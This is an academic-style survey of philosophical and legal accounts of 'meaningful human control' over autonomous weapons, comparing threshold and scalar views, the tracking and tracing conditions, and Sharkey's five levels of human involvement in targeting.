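One reply is that a vague word can still have clear cases. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. A commander who lets a munition search an empty stretch of sea for one minute is a clear case of control. Article 36's memorandum of November 2013 described the opposite case, a weapon that could "roam at will", killing people without reporting back to anyone. If the first premise is true and the conclusion false, the second premise must fail somewhere. On one philosophical theory, supervaluationism, a vague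 word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. Each of them puts the line at some minute, but no minute is the line on all of them. So it is true that there is a line, though not true of any particular minute that the line is there.

This answers the objection that a vague threshold is not a threshold, but it doesn't help a commander who wants to know whether six hours is too long. For her, the better reply is that lawmakers can set a cutoff. Human Rights Watch notes that other legal frameworks already treat control as a threshold for liability. Roff and Moyes mention command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders answerable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine applies only if the commander had "effective control" over the subordinates. Authority over soldiers comes in degrees, but a court must still decide whether the accused had enough of it.

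A treaty could likewise set a limit of six hours. But a limit of three weeks would be just as precise, so drafters would need to use the clear cases, which show the range within which a reasonable limit can fall. A single limit would also be a poor measure of control because, as Article 36 points out, a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land. Drafters could set separate limits for sea, land and air, but this would make the treaty longer.

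A commander has more control over a two-hour search than over a five-hour one, and someone who prefers a scale might still object that control over the two can't be equally "meaningful". John Rawls addressed a similar question about human equality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People have the capacity for a sense of justice to different degrees, but he held that everyone who has it to a certain minimum degree is owed equal justice. He compared this to the points inside a circle, some of which are closer to the centre than others, though all are equally inside it. He called being inside a "range property", meaning that everything within the range has it equally, although the underlying quantity varies.

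The comparison shows that a threshold account can admit degrees of control without contradicting itself. It doesn't show where the threshold lies, because "adequate information" lacks the sharp boundary of Rawls's circle. Defenders of the threshold also need a separate reason why being inside the circle should matter more than the distance from its centre, which is all that matters to someone aiming at a bull's-eye.

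Article 36's legal argument gives a reason to treat human control as a threshold. The rules on precautions in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 36 takes this to mean humans, who must judge each attack in the circumstances of the time, so a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. On this view, the test is whether somebody made a legal judgement about the attack on a reasonable basis. Better information may improve the judgement, but whether somebody made one is still a yes-or-no question.

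That is a good reason to treat the commanders inside the range alike when asking whether they have done this part of their duty, but the differences between them still matter, because people living near the target are safer with the commander who knows more. A government might also stretch the meaning of "attack" by describing three weeks of strikes by a swarm as one attack, so that a single judgement would cover them all. Article 36 wanted a requirement of human control partly to prevent this.

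### "A matter of degree"

Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University and Oxford, defends a scalar view of control in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. He considers weapons that "learn", meaning that they adjust their own functioning as circumstances change. Some people argue that such weapons are too unpredictable for meaningful human control. Miller replies that control "is a matter of degree", and that unpredictability can reduce it without necessarily eliminating it. For him, the question is whether the loss of control is morally acceptable in light of everything else. He suggests that supporters of a ban argue instead that a human has some control over these weapons, but that this control is not meaningful because it is not morally acceptable.

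According to Miller, whether that is so depends on several factors. One is whether the weapon is unable to update itself during a mission, which makes it more predictable. Others are whether it carries only a small charge, travels only a few kilometres and has good sensor data, and whether civilians left the area long ago. "More problematically", he adds, the moral stakes may also matter, for instance if a country faces a threat to its existence, as Ukraine arguably does.

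The sorites is not much of a problem for this view, because each extra minute takes away a little control and makes the launch slightly harder to justify. But on this view, "meaningful" no longer describes control. Two commanders with the same weapon, information and switch could differ in whether their control was meaningful, only because one commander's country was about to be conquered. It would be clearer to say that both have the same modest amount of control, and that one has a stronger reason to use the weapon anyway.

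Miller doesn't apply the scale everywhere. He would prohibit "human out-of-the-loop" weapons, which their operators cannot override once they are active, and he accepts others only under restrictive conditions. In one case he discusses, a single attacker is close to civilians, and the operator could physically override the weapon but has no time to make an informed and reasonably reliable judgement about whether to do so. Miller thinks that using the weapon could still be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill huge numbers of civilians. So he requires a working override as a firm minimum for the causal component, but allows high stakes to outweigh a serious lack in the epistemic one. He can defend this requirement by pointing out that an override at least lets the operator shut down a malfunctioning weapon. But it gives nearby civilians little protection if the operator can't tell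 a correct target from a mistaken one.

### Crootof's floor

Crootof accepts that imprecision has benefits when many states must agree on a rule for a new technology, but wants to limit it with an "interpretive floor" of the existing requirements of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Meaningful human control may add to these requirements but must not weaken them. The proposal is somewhat urgent because, Crootof reports, some people have concluded from the lack of opposition to the principle that it is already customary law and binds every state. If they are right, governments have an obligation whose content they have never agreed on.

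Under the floor, no amount of human control excuses disproportionate harm, so a government could not justify a strike on a crowded apartment block by saying that a well-informed officer considered it for an hour and approved it. The floor also rules out insisting on a bomber with a pilot on board when a precision-guided munition would kill fewer civilians.

It is less clear that the floor requires any human control. If the three duties concern only what happens to targets and civilians, a weapon that chose its targets without supervision could meet the floor with nobody in control of it, as long as it was accurate enough for every attack to satisfy all three. Crootof's floor would then be a minimum of protection, and a separate rule would have to set the minimum of control.

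The result changes if the duties themselves require human judgement, as Article 36 believes. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe agrees, arguing that some of the judgements the law calls for reflect ethical considerations and cannot rest on numbers or technical indicators, so "at least a minimum degree of human control is indispensable". It also argues that the duty of precaution requires users to be able to adjust or nullify the weapon's effects if necessary, which they can do only if they can reasonably foresee how it will react. This sets a minimum for both the causal and the epistemic component of control. Horowitz and Scharre would reject part of it, because they require no power to intervene after launch.

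Even this reading relies on vague terms. A commander who can't tell whether her information is "adequate" won't find it much easier to tell whether she has taken all "feasible" precautions or whether the expected harm to civilians is "excessive". Article 36 remarked in 2013 that nobody can explain where the tipping point of proportionality lies, because finding it takes a moral judgement. The reading still helps, because military lawyers already have to interpret "feasible" and "excessive" for ordinary attacks and can argue from earlier cases, whereas "meaningful" has no such history. But few of those cases will help them decide how many hours a loitering munition may search.

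## Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions

Article 36 and later writers listed what people need in order to control an attack, but said little about why those things should amount to control. Philosophers have long asked how much control a person must have over an action before others may fairly blame her for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted one answer to weapons. They considered not just the operator but the whole system of people, machines and procedures through which an army uses force, and set two necessary conditions for control. Under "tracking", this system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and her own responsibility for it.

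### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used the term "guidance control" for the control a person needs over an action to be morally responsible for it. She has guidance control if the process that led to the action was "moderately reasons-responsive" and her own. The process might be ordinary deliberation, or deliberation distorted by a drug or a phobia.

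Responding to reasons takes two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to act on them. An agoraphobic may recognise that he ought to go out and help an injured neighbour but be unable to leave the house.

Fischer and Ravizza demand more of receptivity than of reactivity. Receptivity must be "regular", meaning that the reasons a person recognises form an understandable pattern. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe a man who recognises a reason without grasping it. He sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but doesn't see $1,001 or $5,000 as one. Reactivity need only be "weak", meaning that in at least one possible situation, the same process would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

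"Moderate" responsiveness is therefore a threshold on a capacity that comes in degrees. One person may recognise more moral reasons than another, and act on them in many more situations, but both can be above the threshold. Its position is also open to dispute. According to Coates and Swenson, the philosopher Michael McKenna wants to raise the threshold, so that reacting to a reason in just one possible situation would no longer be enough.

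The process is the person's own if she has "taken responsibility" for it. She must see from her evidence that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The coin doesn't respond to reasons, but she knew that when she chose to rely on it, so she can't blame it for the outcome. If others have brainwashed a person, however, his behaviour may respond to reasons, but those reasons aren't his own.

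### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy ammunition trucks on a stretch of road. She wants to stop the ammunition from reaching the front, and she doesn't want to kill civilians. Its engineers trained the munition's recognition software on photographs of military trucks, nearly all of them under camouflage nets. On the first afternoon, the munition destroys an ammunition truck and hurts no civilians.

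This good result doesn't show that the system tracks her reasons, because the software may have learned to recognise nets, in which case the munition would also have dived onto a farmer's lorry with a net over the hay. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a real program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To rule out such cases, they too draw on Nozick's condition for knowledge. If children were at the target, the system would have to register them, and if there were none, it would have to register that too. It would then also have to change its behaviour as the human reasons require.

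Suppose the engineers correct the mistake and the munition now recognises the trucks themselves. It still can't detect people, so it would strike a parked truck with children playing around it. The commander could wait for better software, or she could confine the munition to a road that all civilians have left and have a drone crew watch the road and call off the munition if anyone returns. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of solution. They suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself. The arrangement as a whole has to respond to the reason for sparing civilians, even if the munition alone does not.

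Weak reactivity would be far too low a standard of reliability for a weapon. The munition would meet it if it held back in just one possible situation, such as one where all the children wore reflective jackets. Fischer and Ravizza can set a low standard for people because they think that anyone who can react to one sufficient reason has a general ability to react to others. Software that can detect a reflective jacket may have no such ability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead require responsiveness on a "sufficient number of occasions", and accept that in practice someone may have to set a "reasonable threshold" for reliability, depending on the purpose.

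### Tracing

Responsibility theorists often use the example of a drunk driver. At the moment of the crash he may be too drunk to control the car, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to several people and machines. For example, an airline pilot should check that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. He can't inspect everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the system fails through no fault of his, responsibility may trace back to them. The designers also have a duty to make his check possible.

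The munition's engineers know that it can't detect people, but they assume that deciding where to use it is the commander's job. The commander knows that she will be held responsible for its strikes, but an impressive demonstration has persuaded her that it avoids civilians. Tracing requires at least one person who understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it, and here no one does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the result a responsibility gap. Training the commander in the munition's limits would close the gap, but adding an operator who understood neither the weapon nor their responsibility would not.

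They doubted in 2018 that commanders could meet this condition under the practices of the time. They cited Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, which includes its explosive power, whether it could comply with the law in the place where she would use it, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over.

The condition also has a loophole, because the person only has to be "in the position to understand" these things. A commander with an unread test report on her desk is in that position. This is the right result for deciding who is to blame, since she shouldn't escape blame by not reading. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and for that the commander has to have read the report.

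### From conditions to criteria

"Necessary condition" suggests a test that a system passes or fails, but words like "sufficient" don't specify what it takes to pass. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, remarks that it is unclear whether the original account is discrete. The most natural reading is that there is a threshold that varies with context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think, for example, that a robot in a hospital should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop. They also write about "enhancing" meaningful human control, which would make little sense if control could only be present or absent.

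A year later, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) explicitly treated meaningful human control as a matter of degree. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, they reinterpreted the two conditions as criteria for assessing the *extent* of such control, a shift they called "subtle but substantial". On their account, a system is under meaningful human control to the extent that its behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons.

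They arranged those reasons by how closely each bears on what the system does, to help designers identify them. A driver's intention to brake now is "proximal". Her plan to get home safely is more distal, and the traffic laws and social norms behind the plan are more distal still. More distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex. Only the order matters, so a constant delay between a decision and the system's response makes no difference. A rover on Mars may turn about 14 minutes after someone on Earth decides to steer it away from a crater, but that decision is still the most proximal reason for the turn.

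Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the ordering to the fatal crash of a Tesla on "Autopilot" in 2016. The car responded well to the driver's proximal intentions, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. It responded badly to his more distal intention to arrive alive. Its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and it had no way of detecting that he wasn't ready to take over and then bringing itself safely to a stop. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails.

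The commander with the munition is in nearly the reverse position. She has a plan for the road but no intention about any particular truck, much as a train passenger plans to get home without intending any particular speed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't consider this a defect in itself, but they worry about people who hold "very loose reins" because their general plans depend on processes they don't understand. The scale can't show when the reins are too loose, because it ranks reasons by their closeness to the behaviour, and a weapon that responds to a closer reason isn't necessarily under more control.

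### Scoring the second condition

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, went further towards measurement. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, present the "evaluation cascade", a table for scoring how well a system meets the tracing condition. Assessors score each person involved on a six-point scale for four aspects: the exertion of operational control (A), the involvement of a human (B), the ability to understand and use the system (C), and the ability to understand one's moral responsibility for it (D).

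They take the highest score anyone has on each aspect. Then they work down from A to D, at each step keeping the lower of the new score and the one carried down from above. The last number is the result. If s(i, k) is the score of person i on aspect k, this amounts to

T = min over k of [max over i of s(i, k)]

Under this rule, a high score on one aspect can't make up for a low score on another, but one person's high score can make up for another person's low score on the same aspect. That causes a problem in the munition case. Suppose that A and B both score 5, and that the engineer and the commander score as follows on the other two aspects.

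| | Understands the weapon (C) | Understands her responsibility (D) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Commander | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | |

The cascade gives 5, even though the tracing condition was meant to detect this gap. Santoni de Sio and colleagues state that at least one agent must have both technical expertise and moral awareness. To respect this, assessors would have to take the lower of each person's scores on C and D, then choose the person for whom that score is highest, which gives 2. The published method takes the highest scores first, so its result can never be lower than this one, and wherever the two differ, the published result is too high.

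Santoni de Sio and colleagues insist that exerting meaningful human control "is not binary", and that several people may have it to different extents. They also hold that the theory doesn't determine how much control a person needs to be a suitable target for moral responsibility, which depends on further philosophical, cultural and social questions. So the later versions of the account treat control as a matter of degree and leave others to set the threshold.

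In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021) keep both conditions as necessary and translate them into four properties that designers should aim for. Designers should specify the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and ensure that people and machines understand the situation in compatible ways. A person's responsibility should be in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system. Finally, the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their responsibility. For the munition, the first property would mean stating in advance that it may search only roads without civilians. The third is most clearly a matter of degree, since the commander would bear less responsibility if she had little say over where her superiors sent the weapon.

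Researchers on automated driving have since tried to measure drivers' control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines behavioural data with questionnaires to assess "to what extent" different ways of sharing the driving let people experience meaningful human control. Using both is sensible because a questionnaire alone measures only how much control people feel they have, and the commander would have rated hers highly after the impressive demonstration.

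### Responsibility and degrees of blame

If control comes in degrees, responsibility might too. Fischer and Ravizza thought that responsibility has only a threshold, while blameworthiness comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson argue that responsibility, like blameworthiness, comes in degrees once a person is above the threshold.

In Coates and Swenson's main example, two friends each fail to keep a promise to collect someone from the airport. Marcia is depressed and can't get off the couch. Thomas wants to watch a film he has seen many times. Both would have got up if offered a million dollars or if there had been a fire, so both are at least weakly reactive and both are responsible. But Thomas would have gone if the television programme had been slightly duller, whereas Marcia needed something as drastic as the fire. Coates and Swenson measure this difference in reactivity by how much the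 world would have had to change for the same process of deliberation to lead each of them to go. A person is more responsible, and more to blame, when a smaller change would have been enough.

Receptivity also comes in degrees. A 14-year-old and a 37-year-old who rob shops might both have stopped if they had noticed the security cameras. Coates and Swenson consider the teenager less responsible because she is less able to appreciate the moral reasons against robbery.

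Two commanders who launched the munition without reading the test report can likewise deserve different amounts of blame. Suppose one skipped it because she was late for dinner, and the other because she had been under fire for three days without sleep. Both could have read it, so both are above the threshold, but the second deserves less blame. Dana Nelkin also ties blame to difficulty, which she thinks may lie in the effort or the sacrifice that acting well demands. But difficulty can't be the only factor. If one exhausted commander launched to save a trapped patrol and another to beat a rival unit to the target, most people would blame the second more, even if reading the report would have been equally hard for both.

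Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, similarly combines a threshold with a scale, holding that some actions are free and others are not, but that free will also comes in degrees of sensitivity to reasons. Kant, by contrast, regarded every human action as either entirely free or entirely determined by nature. *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* argues that this leaves him unable to adequately explain why some people are more responsible than others. A threshold with no degrees above it would have the same problem with the sleepless commander.

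But greater responsiveness can't simply mean greater blame, because a commander could then reduce her blame by choosing a weapon that was worse at telling trucks from lorries. Coates and Swenson face a similar problem in the case of a racist who has dulled his own sensitivity to moral reasons through years of hateful thoughts. They reply that he remains responsible because he brought this on himself. The same reply applies to the commander, whose responsibility traces back to her choice of weapon. Her blame may therefore increase as the weapon's tracking gets worse, provided she knew or should have known how poor it was.

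### Objections and replies

Critics such as the philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell require a person to make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. The two conditions don't require this, so a weapon could satisfy both while everyone responsible for it was asleep. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes an arrow that corrects its own flight to stay on the path a human has programmed, and concludes that the arrow abides by human intent but "is not controlled by a human".

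Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that morally relevant control doesn't have to be close to its effects in space or time. They partly agree with the researcher Mark Roorda, who argued that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. But they reject his assumption that existing procedures would be enough for any future weapon. They judge that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if they began attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment.

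The reply is convincing as long as the relevant reasons stay the same. If a ceasefire begins an hour after launch, the commander has a decisive reason to stop, but a munition that nobody can contact won't respond to it. So on a long mission, tracking may itself require a means of recall. The reply has less force against someone who thinks that a moral agent must consider each person before killing them, since a weapon could track reasons perfectly without any moral agent doing this.

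Another objection is that the account doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that the original theory requires little more than that the reasons be human. A commander may want to destroy the truck at once, while the legislators who wrote the army's rules want her to wait until the road is clear, and no munition can respond to both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left this open on purpose, because deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms the system should follow, and people can disagree about that while accepting the theory. The ordering of reasons from proximal to distal helps to list the candidates but provides no way to choose between them. It is reasonable for a general theory of control to leave that choice to others, but it means that two governments could apply the tracking condition to the same weapon and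 reach opposite verdicts.

The gap matters most when the commander's reasons are bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They hold that the attack is under meaningful human control because the weapon responds to her actual reasons. In their view, control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Treating the attack as controlled keeps the blame on her, but it is hard to reconcile with a condition that requires responsiveness to relevant *moral* reasons.

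In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the system must track normative reasons, the ones that actually count for or against an action, and that a system tracking the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* endorses this distinction, holding that it isn't enough for a system to respond to whatever happens to motivate the person in charge. On this reading, the unlawful attack fails the tracking condition, so her blame must rest on something else, such as her understanding of what the weapon would do.

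Veluwenkamp adds that the revised account conflicts with moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, that hold that everyone has the same reasons. Tracking can help show who is responsible only if the reasons belong to particular people. A weapon that responded to reasons shared by everyone would track the commander's reasons no more than anyone else's.

A weapons treaty could avoid much of this dispute by specifying the relevant reasons itself. It could require states to show before deployment that a weapon, together with its crew and procedures, would withhold an attack whenever distinction or proportionality required it. It could also require them to name a person who had understood the test results and accepted responsibility for the weapon's use. Such a treaty would permit attacks that nobody was watching. Its drafters would still have to decide how often the weapon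 may fail to withhold an attack when it should.

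## Sharkey's five levels and a minimum that changes with the context

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions apply to a whole system of people and machines, and leave open what the person at the screen should be doing. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, concentrated on that person. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, borrowed from research on how people supervise machines and sorted weapons by how the human and the program share the choice of target:

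1. A human deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects one target, and a human has to approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks with no human involved.

The numbers go up as the human does less, so level 1 is the top rung of the ladder.

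### Which levels Sharkey accepts

Sharkey bases his verdicts on the psychology of reasoning. People use fast, automatic thinking to ride a bicycle and slow deliberation to make diplomatic decisions. Deliberation needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt and invent explanations, so men loading muckrakes onto a truck can look to them like men loading rifles. They also ignore whatever is out of view, so a man shooting at a wolf among his goats can seem hostile if they haven't noticed the wolf. And they tend to accept suggestions, so it matters whether the human or the program names the target first.

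Level 1 is Sharkey's ideal, and it includes five conditions he considers necessary for meaningful human control. The commander must have the full awareness, time to deliberate and means of aborting the attack that his committee had called for in 2014. She must also be able to notice and react to changes since the planning, and be actively thinking about the attack. Level 2 "could be acceptable" if she really deliberates about the options, though Sharkey warns that people given a ranked list tend to take whatever is at the top.

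Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Level 4 adds time pressure, which he blames for the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq. It also reverses the presumption in international humanitarian law that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, because an operator who is still unsure when the time runs out has in effect allowed the attack. He rejects level 5 because the weapon both selects the target and applies the force.

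Sharkey's verdict on level 3 has changed over time. Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, called it unacceptable. A month later, Sharkey's summary in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the record of an expert meeting in Geneva, said that it could be acceptable if the operator had adequate time. By 2018 he had gone back to rejecting it. The more lenient verdict fits his five conditions better, since an operator with an hour, a clear picture and an abort switch could meet all of them while approving a machine's choice. The stricter verdict makes more sense as a rule for armies, because if most operators stop looking once a machine has given them a single answer, an army can't rely on having the few who don't. But his worry about ranked lists suggests that the same reasoning might count against much of level 2.

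### What the order leaves out

Sharkey's five levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. Renumbering them 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would lose no information, so it makes no sense to say that an army using level 1 for half its strikes and level 5 for the rest averages level 3.

The steps also differ in kind. Moving from level 1 to level 2 changes who draws up the options. Moving from level 3 to level 4 changes what happens if the human does nothing, so if the operator faints, the attack goes ahead at level 4 but not at level 3.

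The order of the levels also does not settle who has more control in a particular case. Suppose an officer at level 2 has one minute to choose three buildings from a list of twelve, each with its coordinates and a one-line description. Another officer, at level 3, has twenty minutes to approve or reject a strike on one farmhouse. She has watched it by drone for two days and knows that the family left yesterday. The first officer has more options but would not know if one of the buildings was a school. The second officer would notice a child in the yard and could refuse the strike. Most people would say that the second officer has more control, although level 3 ranks below level 2.

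If C(n, x) is the control a person has at level n in circumstances x, which include her information, her time and her freedom to refuse, the ladder supports at most

C(1, x) ≥ C(2, x) ≥ C(3, x) ≥ C(4, x) ≥ C(5, x)

The inequality doesn't determine how C(2, x) compares with C(3, y). It may also be too strong, because Sharkey grants that computers are better than people at searching large sets of data. A program's list might include an isolated depot that the officer would never have thought of, giving her a better choice at level 2 than at level 1. A treaty that required only "level 2 or above" would allow the hurried choice from the list and forbid the careful approval at level 3.

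### Three tasks and a strict default

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) use a slightly altered version of Sharkey's five levels in a policy they call "principled", "differentiated" and "prudential".

It is principled because human control must always fulfil the three roles they assign to it: stopping failures, securing accountability, and leaving decisions about people's lives to moral agents. They argue for each role separately. Even if weapons came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, those mistakes would be different. Testers have caused image-recognition software to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would easily notice.

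Accountability is at risk because a war crime requires intent or knowledge. A commander whose weapon made a bizarre error can plead that she couldn't have foreseen it, and the engineers can say that nobody could test for every battlefield. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that making the state pay compensation would not close this gap, because compensation repairs a harm, whereas a criminal conviction condemns the person who did it. For the third role, they draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who finds it disrespectful to kill people when nobody has decided that they should die. Since all three roles are required every time, doing well at one can't make up for failing at another.

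Amoroso and Tamburrini favor a differentiated policy because they think no single level of control suits every weapon. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That standard is too lax for a weapon that spends hours searching for targets among civilians. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, since it would outlaw Phalanx and Iron Dome, for which human supervision with the power to override may be enough.

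They therefore propose "bridge rules", which state the level of human control required under given conditions. The conditions cover *what* the mission is (attack or defence, against targets known in advance or found on the way, with or without people in them), *where* it takes place (above all, whether civilians are there) and *how* the weapon works. Loitering, learning and swarming all make a weapon less predictable and count in favour of more human control.

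The prudential part is the default that a human must choose the target, at level 1 or 2, unless states have agreed internationally on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that level 3 might be enough for a target that people selected during planning, when the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also be enough for weapons that attack people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because the operator can still check whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering. They would allow level 4 only for defences against objects.

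Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5, but they don't place every weapon that finds its own way to a target there. They count it as level 1 when a commander fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. A Brimstone missile that searches a "kill box" for any tanks in it is a borderline case, which they leave out of the exceptions. They point out that the Royal Air Force had to have the missile modified for Afghanistan so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

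### A rocket shield and a munition over a town

A fixed battery might shoot down rockets aimed at a base, while a loitering munition like the Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours.

| | Rocket defence | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| What | Defends a site against unmanned rockets | Attacks targets it finds during the flight |
| Where | Fixed position, airspace closed to civil aircraft | A town full of civilians |
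| How | Repeats a few programmed actions | Searches for hours and can't tell who is near the radar |
| Required level | 4, once states have agreed on the exception | 1 or 2 |

The battery qualifies for level 4 because an operator can shut it down if it malfunctions, the officer who switched it on can answer for its use, and it isn't choosing people as targets. The operator's role is the weakest of these grounds. Sharkey and Brehm observed that such systems detect and respond within seconds, so people can do little beyond switching them on and off. Two years before their 2021 article, Amoroso and Tamburrini made a similar concession in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* and suggested a display that colours each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile, so that the operator might at least notice something unusual. Although Sharkey rejected level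 4 in general, he wrote in a 2014 footnote that constantly monitored fixed defences of this kind "may be acceptable" against military objects.

If the army moves the battery next to a busy civilian airport, the surroundings no longer fit the exception and the default applies. A human can't choose each incoming rocket in time, so the army may not use the battery there. People who live near the airport lose protection they were counting on. States could negotiate another rule for such places, but until they did, the default would put the risk to passengers ahead of the risk from rockets.

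The munition's mission, the place where it is used and the way it works are all reasons for more control. Although a radar is an object, the exception doesn't apply because it covers only defence. As built, the munition operates without human intervention after launch, so a commander may not send it over the town. She could use a version with a camera and a data link if someone looked at each radar before choosing it as a target.

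Amoroso and Tamburrini explain the danger with a definition of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not follow if she didn't give the order. At launch, she may have good reason to think the order will destroy a radar and hurt nobody. Six hours later, the enemy may have driven the radar up to a school, and the situation is no longer similar to the one she had in mind.

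Each context has a threshold, but the threshold differs between contexts. Higher levels on Sharkey's scale mean less human control, so an arrangement passes only if its level is no higher than the maximum the rules allow in that context. The maximum is level 2 by default, level 3 or 4 under an agreed exception, and never level 5. Speed limits likewise differ between towns and motorways, but each limit still separates legal speeds from illegal ones.

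Passing is necessary but not sufficient. Amoroso and Tamburrini also require operators to be trained, and weapons to give them understandable information and reasons for each suggestion. The officer with a minute and twelve one-line descriptions would not meet these requirements. In their 2019 paper, they accepted that most software based on deep neural networks could not yet provide such explanations, and concluded that weapons that could not do so were incompatible with meaningful control.

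The rules allow the operator to be less active in some settings, such as an empty sea, but only features of the weapon, target and place can justify this. Miller would let a threat to a country's existence justify weaker control, whereas under these rules an army must meet the same level of control however desperate it is.

### Would states lower the bar?

A standard that varies with context lets governments describe the context in whatever way suits them. A government could call a munition defensive because it patrols the government's own border, or call a valley empty because it had told the villagers to leave. The United States said in its 2018 paper that its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting.

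Amoroso and Tamburrini's wording shows that such labels can affect which level a weapon is assigned. Their 2019 version reserved level 4 for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions". A gun that guards a base by shooting at approaching people might fit that phrase, although another of their rules pointed to level 3. The 2021 version changed the phrase to "anti-materiel defensive functions", which excludes the gun.

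They guard against this kind of lowering mainly by not letting any government grant itself an exception. If a new weapon fits no agreed rule, the default applies, so a gap in the rules restricts the army. They contrast this with the ICRC's 2021 proposal, which would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and constrain the rest, but has no strict default for cases nobody foresaw. They are also wary of leaving the matter to national weapons reviews, because a weapon that fails a review today may pass after officials change the policy.

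This works well against governments that want to write their own exceptions, but less well against those that misapply an agreed one, because someone still has to decide whether the valley is empty. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to notify one another of proposed exceptions and give reasons for them. In 2019 they also mentioned a proposal that states keep records of each engagement, which a treaty organisation could ask to see if it had enough evidence of a violation. That might deter some abuses, but any inspection would take place after the strike.

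If exceptions to the strict default need consensus, a hostile government could block one for its neighbour's rocket defences, and the neighbour would then breach the treaty by protecting its towns. Few states with such defences would join on those terms. Drafters could avoid this by writing the uncontroversial exceptions into the treaty from the start and requiring consensus only for later ones.

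### Control before launch

Sharkey's levels describe the human's role in selecting and attacking a target, but critics object that much of the control comes earlier. Umbrello (2021) argues in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* that the usual idea of a fully autonomous weapon is disconnected from how armies plan and make decisions.

Wood (2026) develops the objection in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He argues that a person can keep meaningful control over a weapon she can't guide or stop after launch. His first example is an office thermostat. Once he has set it, it runs the heating without him, but it does so because he wants the room at a certain temperature. He calls such devices "will-extending" and thinks a weapon can be one too if its user understands it well enough to foresee what it will do.

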